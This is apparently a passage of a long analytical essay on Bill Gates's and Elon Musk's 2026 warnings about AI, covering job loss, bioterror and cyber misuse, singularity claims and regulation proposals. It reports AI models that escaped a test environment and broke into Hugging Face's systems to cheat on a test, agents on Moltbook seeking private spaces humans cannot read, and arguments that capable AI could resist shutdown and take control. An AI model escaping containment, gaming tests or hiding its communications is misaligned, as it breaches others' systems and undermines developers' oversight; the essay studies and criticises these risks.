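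Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because an all-out nuclear war might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Gates credited the nonproliferation regime with preventing such a war and suggested that governments consider a global AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He made this suggestion while discussing a race to build cyberweapons, but it could apply to superintelligence too.

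Even so, surviving the nuclear age is weak evidence that the risk was small. If the chance of all-out war had been 1% every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had about a 48% chance of reaching 2023 without one. Nuclear material is also easier to inspect than a program that people can copy, although the large data centers where companies train frontier models are much harder to hide than a copied program.

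Gates also hoped that AI could help solve the problems it creates, for example by detecting deepfakes or finding software flaws before criminals do. Henshall compared this with OpenAI's plan at the time to use AI to help control systems much smarter than people. That plan at least addresses superintelligence, but people would first need to be able to trust the AI helping them.

### The letter of January 2026

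In his annual letter of January 9, 2026, Gates wrote that his optimism now came "with footnotes". Shein (2026), in *Bill Gates*, identified the main ones as bad actors and a changing job market. His concern about bad actors included bioterrorism, according to Pringle (2026). He was still hopeful about what AI could do for health, climate and education, though Fortune (2026) noted that he questioned whether innovation would spread in a way that improved equality.

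He now expected AI to matter much more than he had in 2023. In the July essay he had predicted that AI would affect work as much as the personal computer had, but less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution. In the letter, by Pringle's account, he ranked it above every other human creation. GeekWire quotes him as writing that there is "no upper limit on how intelligent AIs will get". He probably meant that AI won't stop anywhere near the human level, since the literal claim can't be right. Even Chalmers accepted that physics sets a limit. Passing the human level by a wide margin would make superintelligence possible, but it doesn't imply that AI would get from one to the other quickly.

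GeekWire reported that in the letter Gates also likened the situation to his warnings before COVID that the world was unprepared for a pandemic, and that he wanted action before the disruption from AI became unmanageable. This differs from the comparison with cars, for which people made the rules after the crashes, because waiting did great harm with COVID. The new comparison is closer to what Musk told the governors in 2017, when he asked for regulation before the harm. It also fits bioterrorism well, because an engineered disease could spread around the world before anyone had time to change the rules.

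Neither of the two main risks in the letter requires a superintelligence. A terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a disease, and companies could replace workers with machines they fully control. Gates returned to loss of control that August, warning that people might struggle to control some AI systems, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

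## Bill Gates's warnings of August to November 2026

Gates's remark about control was a small part of *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of nearly 6,000 words that he published on August 26, 2026. He wrote that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". He thought preparing for it should be the world's top priority, and over the next ten weeks he repeated the warning on television, on podcasts and at conferences. His remarks about losing control sound contradictory at first, partly because he was discussing several dangers with different timetables.

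### Machines that can think

Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work but did not replace human thinking, so when farm jobs disappeared, people could eventually find work in offices. Gates argues that AI breaks this pattern. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI "for the first time can replace and even exceed human cognition". If he is right, an accounting clerk who retrains for another desk job will have to compete with AI there too.

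He also expects the change to come much faster. The move from farms to offices took generations, and Good Morning America reported his view that personal computers took twenty years to change working life significantly. He thinks AI could transform law, medicine, software and manufacturing within about a decade, because people can use it by talking to it on devices they already own.

According to Gates, the biggest change comes when AI can do a job almost without error. Until then, a company that buys AI needs someone to check the work. Afterwards it has a strong financial reason to remove that person, and once it uses the savings to cut prices, its competitors have to do the same. Musk makes the same argument about competition between the companies that build AI.

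Gates's case for rapid disruption is stronger than his claim that many jobs "will disappear forever". Even if AI were better than people at everything, computing power would still cost money. Companies would use it where it earned the most, which might leave other work for people, though perhaps at pay too low to live on. In one of Gates's examples, a $20-an-hour worker loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. The worker could compete only by accepting half the wage.

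In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint, Gates acknowledges that AI has so far affected white-collar jobs only "modestly", with employment falling among young workers in vulnerable occupations but not among their older colleagues. He also says that unemployment may not reach the 25% it reached in 1933. His forecast therefore depends mostly on the capabilities he expects AI to gain.

Gates comes close to Good's argument in one passage, where he writes that researchers are creating models that can "check their own work and improve themselves" and that AI will soon be substantially better than humans at many tasks. He had suggested nothing like this in 2023. But he is explaining why AI will stop making silly mistakes, such as miscounting the R's in "strawberry", and he doesn't argue that each improvement will make the next one come faster.

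### The dangers in the essay

Gates lists three main risks. The first is job loss. The second is that AI "will empower people (and perhaps AIs) to do more harm". The third is that companion chatbots could replace human relationships and stunt children's development, because they never get angry or push a child to deal with someone different. Gates does not list loss of control as a separate risk, and it appears only in the second, in the parenthetical "and perhaps AIs".

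Most of what he says about the second risk concerns misuse. He reports that the best cybersecurity experts he knows are scared, because attackers are gaining abilities faster than defenders can repair weaknesses. A model that finds flaws for a company to fix can also help criminals exploit them. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes a similar warning about biology, where AI will speed up work on drugs and vaccines but also "make it easier to design a deadly new disease". Gates adds that governments could use AI for surveillance, for manipulating public opinion, and for weapons that kill without a human decision.

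Gates told the New York Times that a few people with access to advanced AI might be able to develop new pathogens, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Wider access would make an attempt more likely. To use invented numbers, if 10,000 people have the skill to make a dangerous germ, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, the chance that somebody tries is about 1% a year. If AI gives a million people that skill, the chance rises to about 63%. Most attempts might still fail, because laboratory work takes equipment, materials and practice as well as knowledge.

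The essay discusses control only briefly. Isidore's *Bill Gates proposes major limits on AI development* quotes Gates's warning that more powerful models could begin to "act against our interests and we could lose control". Gates also wrote that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". According to CzechCrunch's *Miliardář Bill Gates bije na poplach kvůli AI*, he told Reuters that recent break-ins by models under test were astounding.

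Unintended behavior is weaker evidence than it may sound, because every program with a bug behaves in ways its designers didn't intend. A model that breaks into another company's computers is more worrying, since it can get around barriers while pursuing a task, but its developers can still shut it down and change it. To get from there to a permanent loss of control, Gates needs something like Bostrom's argument that a capable machine would have reasons to prevent people from shutting it down or changing it.

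### Why he changed his mind

Gates gave two main reasons for speaking out. The first was that AI had improved much more than he expected. He told the New York Times that technology had stunned him three times, most recently in 2026, when he examined Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic. He said such tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am". Programming is the subject he knows best, so his judgment carries more weight there than it would on biology. But his experience shows only that the tools are capable, and a capable tool could still do exactly what its user wants.

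His second reason was the industry's conduct. For years, he told GeekWire, people in AI had named certain developments as points where they would stop and think hard before going further:

- AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon.
- AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack.
- People become emotionally dependent on machines.
- AI eliminates large numbers of jobs.
- People lose control of the technology itself.

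Gates said the industry was "in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds" and that hardly anyone was saying so.

Gates described the thresholds differently in other interviews. He told Axios that the risks were "all like flashing either yellow or red", which describes warnings rather than thresholds already crossed. He told MIT Technology Review that AI had passed several thresholds, which CzechCrunch lists as biological and cyber risks, the effect on jobs, and psychological dependence, but not loss of control. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gates made a narrower claim in his September interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, that AI crossed the biological and cyber thresholds early in 2026.

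The narrower claim is easier to defend. Gates himself describes the effect on white-collar employment as modest, so it's hard to see how AI has crossed a threshold defined as eliminating large numbers of jobs. Emotional dependence can grow gradually and has no obvious cutoff. A useful threshold needs a test for whether a model has reached it and a set response if it has. Gates's own list is open to the criticism he made of a White House program under which companies voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing before release. He told GeekWire the program was "empty" and asked what threshold the government was examining and what it would do when a model crossed it.

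Gates relied partly on other people's judgment about whether AI can be controlled. He cited a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt said that developers understand less of what happens inside AI systems as the systems become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against their makers. The episode's title is a question about what happens once AI can automate AI research, which is the loop in Good's argument. Gates concluded from the interview that experts doubted they could control such systems.

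He also said that all the heads of AI companies he knew, "which is basically everybody but Elon", were worried in private. By his account, people in the industry who admit to downsides are told they are hurting efforts to raise trillions of dollars. His audience can't check private conversations, just as the governors couldn't check what Musk had seen in 2017. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned about AI openly, and Gates complained that people were attacking Amodei for it.

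Gates conceded to the New York Times that he might be a flawed messenger because of his wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. According to Tech Brew, he also told Axios that his past relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which he called a "huge mistake", could make his voice carry less weight. GeekWire notes that nobody has accused Gates of wrongdoing. None of this affects whether AI is dangerous. Financial interest explains his position less well than it might have in 2023, when opposing a pause suited Microsoft. The tax he now proposes would raise costs for the company's customers.

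Gates gave his predecessors too little credit when he told Semafor he was shocked to be "sort of the first one" to call the situation crazy. Musk had been making much the same complaint for a decade, and Gates had signed the statement on extinction risk three years earlier.

### When people might lose control

His remarks from August to November put different dangers at different distances:

| Date and setting | What Gates said | Danger |
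|---|---|---|
| Late August, GeekWire | "We're seeing lack of control" already | Loss of control |
| August 26, Axios | The bad effects are imminent, except those of robots | Several, including misuse |
| September 27, NBC | AI is not now getting completely out of control, and misuse is more urgent | Both |
| September 29, Ezra Klein | AI crossed biological and cyber thresholds early in 2026 | Misuse |
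| October 11, CNN | Loss of control is years away | Loss of control |
| Late October, Royal Society in London | It could come before the 2030 World Cup | Loss of control |
| November 4, Financial Times summit | A biological attack using AI could be much worse than COVID | Misuse |

Gates's August and September remarks are compatible if control can be partly lost. A model that escapes from a test is temporarily out of its developers' control, so in that sense people were already seeing a lack of control. On NBC, Gates denied only that AI was getting completely out of control. *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards* (Chen, 2026) reported that he considered bad actors with access to AI tools the more present danger.

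The two October remarks don't conflict either. The 2030 World Cup begins a little more than three and a half years after the Royal Society event, so a loss of control could be years away and still happen before the tournament. Gates also said only that it could happen by then. Someone who put the chance at 15% by June 2030, and thought 2040 was the most likely date, could honestly make both statements. But the statements would give very different impressions to audiences that heard only one of them.

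His claim that the industry is crossing every threshold is harder to reconcile with the rest of what he says. If complete loss of control is years away, the industry is not crossing that threshold in the sense that he says AI has crossed the biological one. He seems to have treated early signs of a danger as the danger itself. The remark is best read as a warning that a problem he had expected "many years from now" has begun to appear in a small, reversible form.

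Even so, his timetable had become much shorter since 2023, when he thought superintelligence could be a decade or a century away. The comparison is loose, because losing control doesn't require superintelligence. A system that was good at breaking into computers and copying itself might be very hard to stop even if it were worse than people at most other things. A machine could also be far more intelligent than anyone alive and still accept correction. So when Gates talks about machines that exceed human thinking, he isn't necessarily predicting that people will lose control.

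Gates's most frightening warning concerned misuse. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes him as a former optimist who now called AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near". He told NBC that AI was powerful enough to cause events leading to a billion deaths, but that it would be very hard to wipe out all of humanity, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh (2026). A billion deaths would be about one person in eight, worse than any disaster in recorded history. Humanity would survive, but the event could still be an existential catastrophe if civilization never recovered. Gates said AI could cause such an event but gave no probability that anyone would use it to do so.

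Osmonbekov also reports Gates's view that a kill switch won't be enough. A kill switch mainly defends against a system that disobeys its owner. A terrorist running an obedient model on his own computers would control the switch himself. This weakness differs from the one Bostrom worried about, because the machine isn't resisting anyone.

### Slowing down

In 2023 Gates had asked why anyone should stop developing AI, but by August 2026 he wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow it globally. He didn't expect such a plan because economic and geopolitical pressures were too strong. He told GeekWire that most people in the industry would say they might slow down if everybody else did, a standoff Musk had described in 2017.

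Gates sounded firmer in mid-September, shortly after Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace. In an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said humanity should slow the development of the most powerful systems to gain time to prepare, according to Babel's report *«Людство не готове до таких масштабних змін»*. He didn't oppose AI in general, and his foundation had recently committed a billion dollars to making useful AI affordable, including in health care.

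This is a large change from 2023, and a reasonable one if his estimate of the danger rose. It doesn't resolve his earlier objection that a pause might not work globally. Gates also sees a drawback to delay that Bostrom's argument tends to leave out. He expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, so people there might lose the most from a slowdown that covered every use. Restricting only the most powerful systems would reduce that loss if weaker models could do most of the useful work.

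### His other proposals

Gates's highest priority was to create new institutions. He wanted national bodies that could set priorities across government departments, because a labor ministry may understand unemployment but not the safety of AI systems. In *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto*, Alexander (2026) quotes Gates's plan for an international organization with elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

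Each of those arrangements had an advantage that AI regulation may lack. Inspectors can measure nuclear material, airlines need common rules to land abroad, and manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A country that gives up a more capable AI model has no equally capable substitute and may lose ground to a rival. The nuclear comparison is probably the most useful, because inspectors could at least find large data centers.

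Gates said that building the whole framework would take years, which is a slow response to dangers he considered imminent. It also makes it much less reassuring to describe loss of control as "years away". If the framework and loss of control are both four years away, the institutions may not be ready in time.

He proposed a more immediate measure to GeekWire, requiring monitoring of any model that can design new molecules. The rule would cover free models as well as commercial ones, and would have to stop a company from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. This is his most practical answer to biological misuse because it specifies which models to regulate and what to require. It would be difficult to apply to models that people can download, since the developer can't see what happens on someone else's computer. A government might have to forbid the release of downloadable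 models that can design molecules, and it would need other countries to do the same.

His other two proposals concern work. He would tax robots and the tokens (small units of text or other data) that AI systems process. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately, so the current tax system encourages employers to replace workers with robots. TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* points out that he gave no detailed rate.

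The tax rate matters a great deal. With the usual 7.65% payroll tax, Gates's $20 worker costs an employer about $21.50 an hour. The same tax on the $10 robot would raise its cost to about $10.80, and the employer would still choose the robot. To save that job, the tax would have to more than double the robot's cost. Gates claims only that a tax would slow the change "a little" and raise money for retraining and support, and it could do both. But because Gates wants to spare purely beneficial uses, a token tax would also require the tax office to know what each token was for, and a token count doesn't show whether a hospital is using them for diagnosis or a company is using them to replace its clerks.

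He would also keep some work for people, a category he calls Human Reserved. He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but decide not to. A robot could tell a patient that a disease is incurable, but Gates thinks a person should do it. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) distinguishes jobs that would be reserved permanently from those that would be protected temporarily, such as the jobs of factory workers late in their careers. With help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Gates has explored ways to reserve up to 40% of work for people, including shorter workdays and earlier retirement.

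The permanent kind looks easier to defend, because families can't import bedside care from a country that allows robots to provide it. They can buy imported goods made by robots, so protecting factory jobs would also require trade barriers or subsidies. Gates recognized the trade problem and said he didn't yet have an answer to it or to the question of who would decide which jobs to reserve.

Critics disagreed more about the remedies than about whether there was a problem. In its headline for the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's response, GeekWire wrote that Gates had "the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription". Alexander thought the robot tax was the proposal most likely to become law, because it would appeal to voters anxious about AI and to governments short of money. CTV News expected strong resistance from Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, where many blame "doomer" attitudes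 for AI's bad reputation.

Gates had anticipated the objection that taxing machines is economically inefficient. He said critics who raise it overlook the value of work to individuals and society. With innovation speeding up, he thought people could afford "a little inefficiency" to keep others employed. He also said he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of AI that could help someone start a pandemic.

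Taxes and reserved jobs would do little about either misuse or loss of control. Mandatory monitoring addresses misuse, and a slowdown backed by international inspections could reduce both dangers, but these measures need the cooperation Gates found hardest to imagine. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, he complained at the Financial Times summit in November that international efforts had stalled and would achieve little without the United States. He thought the only question left was how many bad events it would take to change the White House's position. Waiting for such events might work for cyberattacks or even epidemics, but a permanent loss of control could not be corrected afterward.

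## Elon Musk's claim in 2026 that the singularity has begun

While Gates was warning that people might lose control of AI within a few years, Musk was saying that the singularity had already begun. He said so in at least five short posts on X (formerly Twitter) between January and November 2026. He didn't define the word in them, so the best clues to what he meant are the events he was reacting to and two long interviews.

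### Coding projects and chatting bots

On January 4 Musk posted, "We have entered the Singularity." He was replying to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that he had done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years.

Holz's experience suggests that AI can make a skilled programmer much more productive, which fits the modest form of the accelerating change thesis. But he chose the projects himself and could have stopped using the tools, so nothing about his holiday was irreversible or beyond human control. Fast coding would be better evidence of a singularity if it helped developers build better AI, which would then code faster still, but one person's hobby projects can't show that this is happening.

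Musk had already made the claim in late 2025, in an interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the investor Dave Blundin that came out on January 6, 2026. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Diamandis asks for his timeline and Musk replies, "We're in the singularity." Musk compares the moment to the top of a roller coaster, just before the drop, and says he doesn't know what will happen after the event horizon.

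That is Vinge's idea of a future nobody can predict. Yet in the same conversation Musk forecast AGI in 2026 and AI more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. He also advised people not to bother saving for retirement because it wouldn't matter in ten or twenty years, which is reckless advice if the future really is unpredictable. Since he thought AGI was still to come, he was saying the singularity had begun before any machine could match a person, whereas Good and Vinge both thought the decisive change would require a machine that surpassed people. Musk seems to use "singularity" for a period of very fast change leading up to such a machine.

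Musk expected AI to improve about tenfold a year. He also expected humanoid robots to improve very quickly, because their usefulness depends on software, chips and dexterity, and he thinks each of these is improving exponentially. He called this a "triple exponential", but multiplying exponentials gives another exponential. If each of the three doubled every year, a robot's usefulness would rise eightfold every year. This is the case *k* = 0 in the growth model described earlier, where growth is fast but never becomes infinite.

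Robots that build robots would come closer to a self-sustaining loop. When Blundin asked whether Tesla's Optimus robots literally built robots, Musk said "not right now but will be". He also said that AI couldn't yet do rocket engineering and that it would be nice to hand chip design over to it. By his own account, people were still doing much of the work the loop requires.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, Musk was a little more tentative. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "could be smarter than any individual human this year" and that within five years "it may be smarter than all of humanity combined". ANI (2026) changed "may" to "will" in its headline.

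At the end of January, Musk saw another sign of the singularity in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or sending emails. The agents posted technical tips and complaints about their owners, and one called for private spaces where humans could not read their messages. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that when a businessman posted "We're in the singularity", Musk answered "Yeah." The next day, January 31, he called it "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

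The call for privacy looks like an early attempt to escape control, but Ma points out that people may have written some of the most sensational posts, or prompted bots to write them. Exchanging messages also doesn't necessarily make agents more capable. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher whose post Musk was answering, was more careful. He didn't know whether a coordinated "skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, was on its way, but he was certain that Moltbook was "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale", which could do a lot of damage even without a singularity.

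Musk's remark about the Sun fits his interview with Diamandis, in which he measured a civilization's progress by how much of its star's energy it captures. By that measure humanity has hardly started, and the "early stages" could last for centuries. The remark indicates how much room there is for growth, but not whether growth has become self-sustaining.

### The Hugging Face break-in and Altman's announcement

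On July 22 Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity." *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was replying to a summary of recent advances. The summary included OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test.

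This is better evidence than Holz's coding or Moltbook, because the models did something their developers hadn't authorized. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), the technology analyst Brian Jackson says that escaping would be only one part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and he thinks neither has happened. The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

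Jackson's condition about goals is stricter than necessary, as Bostrom's pi machine illustrates. A better test is whether a system can keep going after its developers try to stop it, and OpenAI's models didn't pass that test.

A few days later Altman, whom Musk was fighting in court, said much the same thing on the Relentless podcast: "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "hugely positive". His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* had already said that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He argued that the change would feel gradual because people soon treat each new ability as routine. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

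Altman may be right about how a singularity would feel, but his version is very hard to test. If daily life seems normal and people remain in charge, an observer can't easily distinguish a gentle singularity from ordinary fast progress. His version also leaves out most of what frightened Vinge, who was hopeful about a soft takeoff for much the same reason Altman is.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that neither man had said what he meant, and tried several definitions himself:

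- **Growth beyond human control.** People can still shut AI off. Somebody at OpenAI launched the test that led to the break-in, without the usual safeguards, and a physical firewall would have prevented it.
- **A merger of people and machines.** Kurzweil's brain implants are decades away, or even centuries.
- **A future nobody can foresee.** Marcus didn't think this point had come either.
- **A machine far beyond any human.** Marcus had listed ten achievements for a bet about AGI eighteen months earlier, and by his count AI could manage no more than two.

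He also mentioned companies that had boasted of replacing workers with AI and were quietly hiring people again.

Marcus makes a good case on the last definition, although he chose the ten achievements himself. He is less convincing about control. He says companies could stop but mainly don't want to, out of greed. Musk argued in 2017 that no company could afford to stop alone. If he was right, each company could switch off its own models but not halt the technology as a whole, which is what the definition of the singularity concerns. But governments or an agreement among companies might halt it, so growth hasn't irreversibly passed beyond human control.

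Marcus preferred Demis Hassabis's word, "foothills". A climber in the foothills still has the mountain ahead and, unlike anything that has crossed an event horizon, can turn back.

### From warning to acceptance

Musk gave his fullest account of the future on July 20, two days before his post, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the video, he guessed that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought the most likely result was an "age of amazing abundance" by 2036, unless something like a world war prevented it. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he expected so much abundance that money would lose its meaning.

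Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether people would still be in control in ten years. Musk said this was unlikely. He said that if AI became vastly more intelligent than people, it was hard to imagine that "the chimpanzees would be in charge".

Musk had used a similar comparison as a warning in 2018, but in 2026 he used it shortly after promising that anyone would be able to have anything they could think of. The comparison supports his claim about control much better than his claim about abundance, because chimpanzees depend on human goodwill and people have not given them abundance. Whether people get what he promised therefore depends heavily on whether the machines care about them.

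In the Diamandis interview, Musk said he thought an AI that valued truth, curiosity and beauty would care about humanity. He thought valuing truth would keep it sane, and illustrated this with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith but also to keep them from knowing about it, and in Musk's reading it solves the problem by delivering them dead. He thought curiosity would lead an AI to protect people because they are more interesting than rocks.

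The advice about truth is sensible, since contradictory orders can produce bad behavior. The argument from curiosity is much weaker, because scientists find laboratory mice interesting and still kill them. A curious machine might also be satisfied with keeping only a few thousand humans. Musk didn't explain how to make an AI value these things, which is the harder part of alignment.

He also argued that there must be many AIs rather than one machine ruling everything, because signals in optical fiber travel only a little over 200 kilometers per millisecond, too slowly to keep distant computers perfectly synchronized. But separate copies with the same goal could cooperate without being a single mind. He expected the AIs to compete and evolve as living things do. Such evolution would weaken LeCun's assurance that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve.

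Musk's fear of AI has grown in one respect. In 2014 he worried that people might lose control of it, and in 2026 he thought they probably would. He changed his mind mainly about what to do. He told Diamandis that he had urged a slowdown for years, decided it was pointless, and concluded that he could be "a spectator or a participant". By participating, he could at least try to influence AI's development. He also thought it was better for one's quality of life to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. That may be good advice about mood, but a mistaken optimist may take no precautions, which is a more serious error than taking unnecessary ones.

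When Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he still saw a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity, he neither confirmed nor withdrew the figure. He had just said the risk was "not zero", and he went on to talk about the eventual death of the universe. She asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. He replied, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." Unlike someone who can refuse to board a rocket, most people affected by AI have had no choice about taking the risk.

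Musk also said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can stop AI, and the likelihood of abundance isn't enough to support it. About 60 million people die every year, or 300 million over five years. If a five-year pause reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average. That is more than the pause would lose if abundance would have prevented a tenth of those 300 million deaths, but less than it would lose if abundance would have prevented half of them, at least counting only people alive today. Counting future generations makes the case for pausing far stronger. Musk could be right about the button, but he would need to say how quickly abundance would save lives and how much safer a pause would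 make AI. In September he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, so he may not have settled the question.

Musk conceded that creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic later grew, had sped AI up, "which wasn't really my intention". That weakens his argument that a careful newcomer makes the race safer. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration", so he could either be sad about it or "join the club". One company may well be able to speed up a race it can't slow down, but that is a reason for him to think hard before joining the race again.

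### Rivals as inspectors

Musk still wanted some safeguards. He proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and that each give its rivals a week or two of early access to new models so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem others had flagged. He wanted the arrangement to begin immediately and said even six months was a long time to wait.

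Musk asked for a regulator in 2017 but now prefers to have rivals judge each other's new models. He argues that an official who isn't working at the frontier can't easily do this. That is a fair point, and rivals also have a strong motive to find faults. But they may exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or overlook them in return for the same favor. A public inspector who could hire experts might avoid both problems.

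The timing is a bigger weakness, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test and a review shortly before release could have come too late. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years* reports that Musk called Amodei very principled and said everyone he had met at Anthropic seemed well-intentioned, but added that good intentions wouldn't remove the risk.

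His plan would go beyond the Frontier Model Forum, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others share information about threats but not their unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Musk's own company, xAI, wasn't a member.

### The announcement of superintelligence

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly prime numbers are spread. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk was replying to a joke by Liv Boeree about a nineteenth-century math question that now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. Musk didn't say which model he meant or offer any evidence.

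The proof is probably sound. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check and had seen at least three others. A person still has to check that the theorem at the top of the file is really Riemann's, because Lean can't. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organizations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture within a day.

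If the proof holds up, AI supplied crucial steps in solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, though it didn't work alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

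This is very strong evidence of superhuman ability in one field, but not of superintelligence. Mathematics in Lean, like Go, gives a program quicker and more reliable feedback than most other work does. Proving a theorem about primes also doesn't by itself improve the next AI, so it isn't evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

The proof does raise a small worry about control. It has about 17 million lines of code, and a written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. This is tolerable in mathematics because Lean checks the reasoning, but nobody has a comparable checker for a military plan or an economic policy. If people relied on arguments in those areas that none of them could follow, mistakes would be much harder to correct.

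LeCun answered Musk within hours. He wrote sarcastically that he had just learned superintelligence existed, and pointed out that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots couldn't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. These are good counterexamples to the claim that AI is better than people at practically everything, and they are awkward for Musk because Tesla develops both self-driving cars and robots. They are less reassuring about danger, because a machine wouldn't need to drive a car to break into computers or design a better AI.

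Marcus explains such announcements by saying that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job. Musk certainly benefits from excitement about AI, but this time he was praising a competitor's work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more cautious on the same day, saying in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Musk had told The Economist that he expected something close to a handover, and in November he welcomed it.

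### His record as a forecaster

For years, Musk has predicted that machines will become smarter than people. In July 2020, according to Improve the News, he said AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years". *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* (PYMNTS) reports a prediction that this would happen by 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a podcast in which Musk made a more unusual forecast, about AI in space.

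| Date of forecast | What he expected | Due | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Late 2025 | Release of xAI's Grok 5 | March 2026 | Missed |
| Late 2025 | AGI | End of 2026 | Disputed |
| January 2026 | AI possibly smarter than any individual human | End of 2026 | True only of some tasks |
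| Late 2025 | Robots better than the best surgeons | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| Late 2025 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Early 2026 | More AI launched into space each year than exists on Earth | 2031 | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | People probably no longer in control | 2036 | Not yet due |

Musk's forecasts of superhuman AI have all been too early so far, but the predicted date hasn't receded by a year every year, as it does in Bostrom's joke. Between July 2020 and January 2026, his date became only about a year and a half later, although he also lowered the standard from "vastly smarter" to "smarter". Anyone who dismissed his forecast in 2020 as made up, and expected little from AI by 2026, would probably have been further from the truth than he was.

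He did get one forecast largely right, about chips and power supplies, which people can count. In early 2024 he predicted that companies would be unable to find enough electricity for all their AI chips the following year. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it couldn't plug in for lack of power.

No unit exists for measuring whether an AI is "more intelligent than all humans combined." If Musk means the total amount of thinking, the forecast could come true once enough copies of a mediocre system are running, and people might still control every copy. If he means a system that could outwit all of humanity acting together, that is the kind of machine Bostrom feared. Only the second meaning gives much support to Musk's prediction that people will lose control by 2036.

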